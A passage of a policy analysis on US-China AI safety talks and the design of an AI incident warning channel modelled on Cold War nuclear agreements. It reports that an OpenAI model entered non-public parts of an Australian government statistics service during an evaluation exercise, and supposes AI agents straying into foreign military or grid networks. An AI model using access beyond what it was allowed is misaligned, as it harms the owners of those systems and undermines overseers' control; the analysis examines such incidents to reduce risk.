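| Human control of nuclear launch | Agreed in 2024 | The US asked China to match its policy, and China did |
| Testing before release | Expected by Bessent, but not in the September texts | The US announced it; Chinese commentators want shared risk grades |
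| Human control of other military decisions | Vague | Bessent reports agreement; China mentions only human control in general |
| Keeping models from non-state groups | Vague | The US named it in May; neither September text mentions it |
| Chip and chip-equipment controls | Excluded | The US kept them out; China protested against restrictions in 2024 |
| China's own misuse of AI | Missing from the September texts | The Biden administration raised it in Geneva |
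| The UN's role in governing AI | Left to other forums | China wants a leading role for the UN; the US has not endorsed one |
| Military crisis communication | On a separate military track | Both governments |

Most of the included items began as American proposals, though China did not necessarily oppose them. Washington has therefore done more to define the content of the dialogue, while China has relied on general principles, such as fairness and a role for the UN, which are hard to turn into agenda items.

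### The argument over chips

One argument for leaving chips off the agenda is that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration was willing to bargain over export controls in AI safety talks. A Chinese demand to do so would probably have prevented the talks or taken them over. Many specialists, including those at IAPS, also favour a limited agenda. One Chinese expert quoted in Concordia AI's newsletter called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and preferred subjects where the risks are clearly shared.

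The events of November lend this case some support. Three days after the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules, the presidents still met and discussed AI, and each government reported some common ground. But a leaders' summit is a strong test only of the wider relationship, and China was hosting the regional meeting and had its own reasons to welcome Trump. Beijing would be more likely to show displeasure by skipping a round of the AI dialogue or keeping it empty of substance, and it is unclear whether that round took place.

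China may have little reason to stay in talks if the agenda is mostly American subjects. The United States has most of the leading AI companies and wants to protect its lead, so working with it on accident prevention can look to China like helping to manage a race that Washington intends to win. Bessent encouraged this reading the day after the Shenzhen summit, when he said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

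China can use the talks to learn about accidents at American companies whose models worry it, ask how Washington regulates them, and appear as one of two leading AI powers. The talks also help to protect a calmer relationship in which China has secured tariff reductions. American chips may matter a little less to China than in 2024 if, as Trump and Bessent say, it has been buying few H200s because it wants to rely on its own chips. But both men have an interest in playing down the effect of American controls. Greer's exclusion also covers chipmaking equipment, which Chinese companies need in order to replace American chips.

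China might stay in the AI dialogue even if it strongly resents the chip controls, which apply whether it attends or not. Suppose, for illustration, that the dialogue is worth 2 to China and a partial relaxation of the controls would be worth 5. Walking out would then make sense only if it had more than a 40% chance of winning that relaxation, because 0.4 × 5 = 2. By tightening the rules in the week of a summit, Washington gave China good reason to think the chance was much lower.

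Governments also leave talks to show anger, not only to win concessions. When China suspended the cyber working group in 2014, it could hardly have expected American prosecutors to drop their charges against its officers, but stopping the meetings was a convenient way to protest. China could likewise cancel the AI dialogue after another round of chip restrictions, particularly if its officials think they would lose little by doing so.

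Keeping chip export controls out of the negotiations was probably necessary to start them, but it does little to protect them. The Geneva talks suggest a modest improvement. At the start of each round, China could state its objection to the controls and the United States could state its complaint about misuse of AI. Neither would have to respond, and the delegations would then turn to the agreed subjects. China would get no chips, but its officials could tell their superiors that attending did not mean accepting the controls.

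### AI in a trade channel

Bessent and He Lifeng, who now lead the AI talks, are more senior than the officials who met in Geneva, whom RSIS describes as mid-level. He Lifeng is a vice premier, and Bessent sees the president regularly. The New York meeting was also part of the eighth round of a trade consultation that already had staff, a schedule and results that both leaders wanted to protect. China accepted an incident channel within a week of Bessent's public proposal. That speed is impressive given that the Geneva talks never led to a second meeting, even if the summit deadline explains much of it.

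Unlike the diplomats and security officials who met in Geneva, trade officials can also offer compensation. If China thinks that reporting accidents mostly benefits the United States, Bessent could in principle offer a tariff concession in return. But either side might then stop reporting accidents during a tariff dispute.

The tariff truce and China's suspension of its controls on rare earths (metals used in electronics and weapons) were both due to expire on 10 November 2026. The governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027. If they do not extend it again, He and Bessent will be arguing about tariffs in the same weeks they are supposed to be setting up an incident channel. They could still agree to keep the channel open, but no published text commits them to that.

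Treasury and commerce officials also lack expertise, since they do not run military software, investigate cyberattacks or test AI models. They can bring in people who do, and the September texts allow this. But the foreign ministry's reply in October shows that even China's diplomats did not want to answer basic questions about the dialogue, and the two militaries are negotiating their crisis memorandum elsewhere. If a navy's AI system disrupted a civilian port in the other country, the trade officials would run the incident channel, the navy would know what its software had done, and diplomats would have to manage the dispute. Unless the two governments decide beforehand who takes the first call, each might lose hours finding the right person.

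Bessent also does not control everything that could upset the talks. The Commerce Department writes the chip rules, and Bessent had voiced disagreement with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over them before playing it down in November. A Chinese negotiator may reasonably wonder whether the Treasury's promise of stability covers Commerce's decisions. In Geneva, Commerce officials were in the room, so a Chinese delegate could at least complain to them directly.

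Dividing the work would keep some of the advantages. He Lifeng and Bessent could approve the agenda and report to the presidents, while technical and military officials ran the incident channel and met on their own schedule. The two governments would need to agree in writing that those meetings and the channel will continue if the trade talks stop. They could do this before 10 January, when the truce next runs out.

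## Designing a warning system for AI incidents

Keeping the incident channel open during a tariff dispute will help only if officials on both sides know when to use it. Washington and Beijing have published no rules for this. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning or shared idea of how to respond to one. Even with the channel open, officials could therefore mistake a technical fault for an attack.

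The channel also has no means of enforcement or verification, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* Its rules therefore have to be ones each government would mostly want to follow anyway. Negotiators need to settle which incidents count, who sends the warning and how fast, what it contains, what the receiver does with it and how to handle misuse. They could borrow wording from three nuclear agreements.

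### Three nuclear precedents

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The word "unexplained" let a government send a warning before it knew the cause. Each country also had to notify the other if its missile warning system detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of war.

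The second precedent followed the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities said nothing publicly for two days, until after instruments at a Swedish plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It requires a state to give notice when an accident has released, or probably will release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The duty covers accidents at private companies under the state's jurisdiction, and an AI agreement would need to do the same.

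A year later, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. American officials used the link between them for the 2016 election warning. The *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, 1987) required each government to run a centre in its capital and send certain missile launch notices through it. Either side could also send other messages as a gesture of goodwill. All messages were confidential unless both sides agreed otherwise.

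| | 1971 agreement | 1986 convention | 1987 centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Possible detonation or alarming signals, with a risk of war | Radiation that may cross a border | Planned missile launches |
| Timing | Immediately | "Forthwith", then updates | Before the launch |
| Contents | Not specified | Eight kinds of data, as far as the state has them | An agreed format |
| Route | Mainly the leaders' hotline | Contact points on duty at all times, directly or through the IAEA | A dedicated link between the two centres |
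| Questions | Either side may ask for information | The sender should answer promptly where practicable | Staff meet at least once a year |

The centres do less than their first supporters wanted. In 1983 a group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed that they also handle nuclear terrorism and discuss military doctrine. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that American negotiators suggested various roles, including notices of military exercises, but the Soviet side insisted on keeping to nuclear matters. The narrow version has lasted, and Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) calls the 1988 agreement on missile launch notices, which go through the centres, a model of technical risk reduction that can survive extreme political tension.

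Gottemoeller and Zhukov compare two episodes to judge whether the centres help. On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on high alert, and the military link in the Pentagon was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". In 1995 Norwegian scientists told Russia's foreign ministry that they would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. Russian radar crews detected the rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the equipment for ordering a nuclear strike.

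Two cases are weak evidence, and Russia might well have stayed calm in 2001 without the message. The 1995 failure is more instructive for a designer, because the Norwegians followed the procedure fully and the warning still got lost between two Russian ministries.

### Deciding what counts

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research for the think tank IAPS, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh define an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or tampered with. The event must also endanger life or property enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. It would also exclude most "systemic risks", a category that Tsinghua CISS suggests borrowing from the International AI Safety Report.

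The definition works better for disasters than for misunderstandings. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally enters a computer network that supports China's missile warning system and does nothing there. The incident harms nobody and needs no large-scale response, but Chinese officers who found the agent could reasonably suspect preparations for an attack. Negotiators could add a second trigger for any unintended entry into systems on an agreed list, regardless of harm. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed protections around nuclear command, energy, finance and healthcare, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Those four would make a reasonable first list.

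Elmgren and Koh would keep clearly hostile acts by a state out of the channel, which is sensible because no government will report its own spying. But the power-grid accident described at the start began with a military system that was deliberately searching foreign networks. The accident most likely to look like an attack may come from an operation that the government running it wants to hide. That government will send a warning only if it can report the malfunction without describing the operation.

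Near misses are harder still. *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) relays a CNN report that American forces nearly attacked a Chinese ship they believed was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. If the report is right, Washington had good reason to investigate its software, but China had seen no attack that it could misread. A rule requiring warnings about events that the other side might mistake for an attack would therefore not have applied. A warning would mainly have revealed to Beijing how close the United States had come to attacking.

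### How many warnings to send

Even with an agreed definition, officials have to judge incidents quickly from partial information. A broad rule will produce many needless warnings, and a strict one will miss some dangerous events. In an invented example, a country has 200 AI incidents a year that might qualify, and its rival could mistake 4 of them for an attack. The broad rule flags 90% of those 4 and 5% of the other 196, while the strict rule flags 70% and 1%.

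| | Broad rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents reported | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Other incidents reported | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| Notices per year | About 13 | About 5 |
| Share of notices that are serious | 27% | 59% |
| Serious incidents missed | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The broad rule wrongly selects only one harmless incident in 20, but harmless incidents are so much more common than serious ones that most of its notices are needless. Moving from the strict rule to the broad one adds about 8 needless notices a year and catches 0.8 more serious incidents. The broad rule is therefore better if missing a serious incident is at least ten times as bad as sending a needless notice. That condition seems easy to meet when the missed incident might start a war.

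The broad rule can lose its advantage if it produces so many trivial notices that the receiving officers start ignoring some. Suppose they act on every notice under the strict rule but on only three in four under the broad one. They would then act on 2.8 serious incidents a year under the strict rule and 2.7 under the broad one. Each extra notice also reveals something about the sender's systems.

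Two grades of notice would help. Officials could send an urgent alert when an incident meets the strict test and a routine notice when it meets only the broad one. If every incident that meets the strict test also meets the broad one, the receiver would get about 5 alerts and 9 routine notices a year, and could wake a minister only for the alerts. For similar reasons, Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers to govern when officials use the channel and how it operates in each case.

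Nobody knows the real figures for either country. The two governments could start with the strict rule and compare their records after a year. The receiver would know of some incidents that alarmed it but never produced a notice, which the sender could not learn on its own.

### Who sends the warning, and how fast

A company will often be the first to know that its model has done something dangerous. It must then tell its government, which must decide whether to tell the rival state. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, stress that a trigger works only if designers know who holds which data at each step. The early steps are currently weak. According to discussions summarised by The Future Society (2026), definitions of AI incidents are inconsistent and organisations detect incidents too late. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting inside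 both countries is underdeveloped, but they would open the channel anyway because improving domestic reporting could take too long.

Which offices should run the warning system is also unsettled. Asia Society names nine American bodies that could help manage advanced AI, from the Treasury to the National Security Agency, and finds that none is clearly responsible for diplomacy with a rival about its risks. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models for the government. China's foreign ministry and internet regulator could run the Chinese end.

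They prefer civilian offices because governments tend to cut military contacts first when relations sour. Jiang wants a military hotline because fast exchanges between automated cyber defences could escalate before anybody understands them. Both concerns are reasonable, and one way to address them is to copy the American nuclear centre, which has a State Department official as director and a senior military officer as deputy. An AI centre with the same arrangement could get answers about a naval drone without depending on the navy to answer a call.

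How quickly a message can be sent depends mostly on how many people have to approve it. Elmgren and Koh report that the existing telephone link between the two defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Gottemoeller and Zhukov point out that notices in an agreed format are in effect pre-authorised, so staff need not consult their leaders each time. Pre-authorisation would be especially valuable in Beijing. AsiaOne quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who expects Chinese officials to wait for a decision from the top leadership, which "may take days if not longer".

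The governments might require a first notice within an hour of learning about a serious incident, even if the cause is unknown, and an update two hours later. The first notice could arrive in time for the people deciding whether to retaliate, but it would come far too late to stop two computer programs from reacting to each other in seconds.

The two governments would probably have to send the notices directly to each other. Under the nuclear convention, states can also send them through the IAEA, but AI has no similar agency, and Washington opposes creating one. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A bilateral line avoids that dispute but leaves out other countries that the same incident may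 affect.

### A draft notice

Suppose state A's AI system has shut down part of state B's power grid by mistake. A's first notice might look like this.

| Field | What A sends | What A withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Effects began about 01:50; notice sent 02:40 | How A found out |
| Event | An AI system under A's jurisdiction has disrupted part of B's power grid | How the system entered the network and which weaknesses it used |
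| Status | Unintended; cause under investigation | What the system was doing there |
| Owner | No entry required | The military unit or company, and the model |
| Control | A stopped the system at 02:25 | How A stopped it |
| Continuing danger | Control computers at two more sites may be affected | The full list of systems it reached |
| Next message | By 04:40 | Nothing |
| Contact | Duty desk, with an agreed code to prove the notice is genuine | Names of the investigators |

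The status field follows Jiang's suggestion that a government should be able to call an AI operation accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The phrase "under A's jurisdiction" comes from the nuclear convention's approach to companies. It lets A take responsibility for dealing with the problem without admitting that its military was involved, although B will probably suspect that it was.

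B's engineers need more than this to repair the grid. The nuclear convention meets a similar need by requiring data that would help other countries limit the harm, but a forecast of where radiation will drift reveals little, and advice on removing hostile software reveals more. A could tell B which computers to disconnect without saying how the system reached them. B's investigators might work that out anyway, so A would have to accept losing some secrecy.

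Elmgren and Koh would limit notices to technical facts and keep accusations out. They list existing templates that negotiators could adapt, including the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents. Starting from a published template would avoid an argument over whose form to use.

### What the receiver does

Gottemoeller and Zhukov say the receiver has to pick up the message and pass it to the agencies responsible, and do both quickly. Norway's notice in 1995 was not passed to the agencies that needed it. B could therefore agree to acknowledge an alert within 15 minutes and send it at once to its military command and network defenders. A test should follow a message all the way to the officer who would act on it.

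B could promise to ask questions through the channel before treating a reported accident as an attack, unless the damage is still spreading. It is unlikely to promise to believe A, or to hold back while its grid is failing. B should also be able to begin the exchange. If it sees an alarming event and has received no notice, it could send an inquiry with the same fields left blank for A to complete, much as the 1971 agreement let either side ask about unexplained nuclear incidents.

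A state can misread even a clear message. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Fixed phrases with agreed translations would make notices less likely to be misread, but they wouldn't prevent B from misreading A's other actions, such as putting its forces on alert while it investigates.

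### The draft notice and a real case

In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. EconoTimes reports that this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients.

The channel between Washington and Beijing would not have covered this case, because the system belonged to Australia. The United States would have notified Australia under a rule like the one in the nuclear convention. The case would be a harder test if the service were Chinese.

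A threshold based only on harm would then require no notice, since nobody lost a service or, apparently, any private data. The list of protected systems might not require one either, because negotiators could disagree about whether a statistics service counts as healthcare. Yet Chinese investigators who traced an intruder in a government network to a leading American AI company might well suspect espionage. The incident therefore deserves at least a routine notice, so the list would have to cover all government networks closed to the public.

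Most of the draft form would be easy to complete. Washington could call the model's entry unintended and say when the company stopped it. It would probably fill in the optional owner field, because naming a company would help show that the American military was not responsible. But the form has no field for what would matter most to Beijing: whether the model had read or copied any data. It needs one, with room for an answer such as "no evidence so far".

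The case also exposes a weakness in the one-hour deadline, which starts only when the government learns of the incident. If a company takes two weeks to notice the intrusion or report it, Beijing could discover it first, and Washington's warning would be useless even though it met the deadline. Each country's own law therefore needs to set a matching deadline for companies to report incidents to their government.

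### Regular contact around the channel

In their IAPS proposal for a standing dialogue, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren make notification one of four functions. Officials would first agree on definitions, then routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and domestic rules, set up procedures for notifying each other, and consult after an incident to review what had happened. The review is easy to neglect, but there B could ask why a notice came late and both sides could adjust the threshold.

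The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, also favours regular contact. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. Steve Kelly had visited China that spring with two other researchers to discuss AI systems that escape human control. In *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), they concluded there was a basis for a structured dialogue on such systems.

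Staff at the nuclear centres test the line every two hours, and they kept sending test and maintenance messages after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. When Russia suspended the New START treaty in February 2023, the United States voluntarily continued to send its treaty notices until June. An AI channel that carried only five real alerts a year would leave its staff idle for about ten weeks at a time, so it would need similar tests and routine notices to keep them in practice.

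The comparison has limits, because Washington and Moscow had thousands of treaty notices to exchange, while the United States and China have no comparable AI agreement that would produce regular messages. Gottemoeller and Zhukov also expect that Beijing would need some convincing, since it is not used to exchanging routine messages without constant supervision from above.

### Leaks, lies and silence

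A critic in either defence ministry could object that notices reveal to a rival which systems fail. A loses little this way in the power-grid case, because B already knows that its lights are out and mostly learns who was responsible. The objection is much stronger when B has not noticed the intrusion, because A's warning would reveal the accident and might end its spies' access to the network. A government may be tempted to stay silent and hope the intrusion is never found, even though B would be angrier if it discovered the intruder later. No design removes that temptation, which is a reason to expect fewer notices than the rules require.

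An attacker might also send a false notice, reporting an "accident" to delay retaliation. As an invented example, suppose half of such events are accidents, an honest state always reports them, and an attacker sends a false report 40% of the time. After a notice, B should put the chance of an accident at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71%. Now suppose the notice also states that the system has stopped, B can see that it has, and only 10% of attackers would give up their attack to make the lie convincing. The chance rises to about 91%. The control field is therefore more useful to B than any assurance about intentions, although an attacker that has already done all the damage it wanted could stop without giving anything up.

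The hardest objection is that the other state may not respond in a crisis. Calls on the hotline between Washington and Beijing went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the 2001 aircraft collision near Hainan, according to Elmgren and Koh. Unlike a call, a written notice can be partly effective without a reply. Armitage's message in 2001, for example, needed only to arrive. If B's desk doesn't acknowledge an alert, A could send the same text through its embassy and the defence link.

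A state may also fail to send a warning, even when the law requires one. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive form of ruthenium. Scientists identified the southern Urals as the most likely source, but Russia denied any accident there and no government sent a notice.

An AI channel could make such silence more dangerous. Once B expects a warning after every accident, it may take the lack of one as proof of an attack, when the real reason is that a company has not yet told A's government about the problem. Even the broad rule in the example misses one serious incident in ten. The two governments should therefore agree in writing not to treat silence as proof of an attack, and that a state that has received no notice will ask the other what happened before assuming one.
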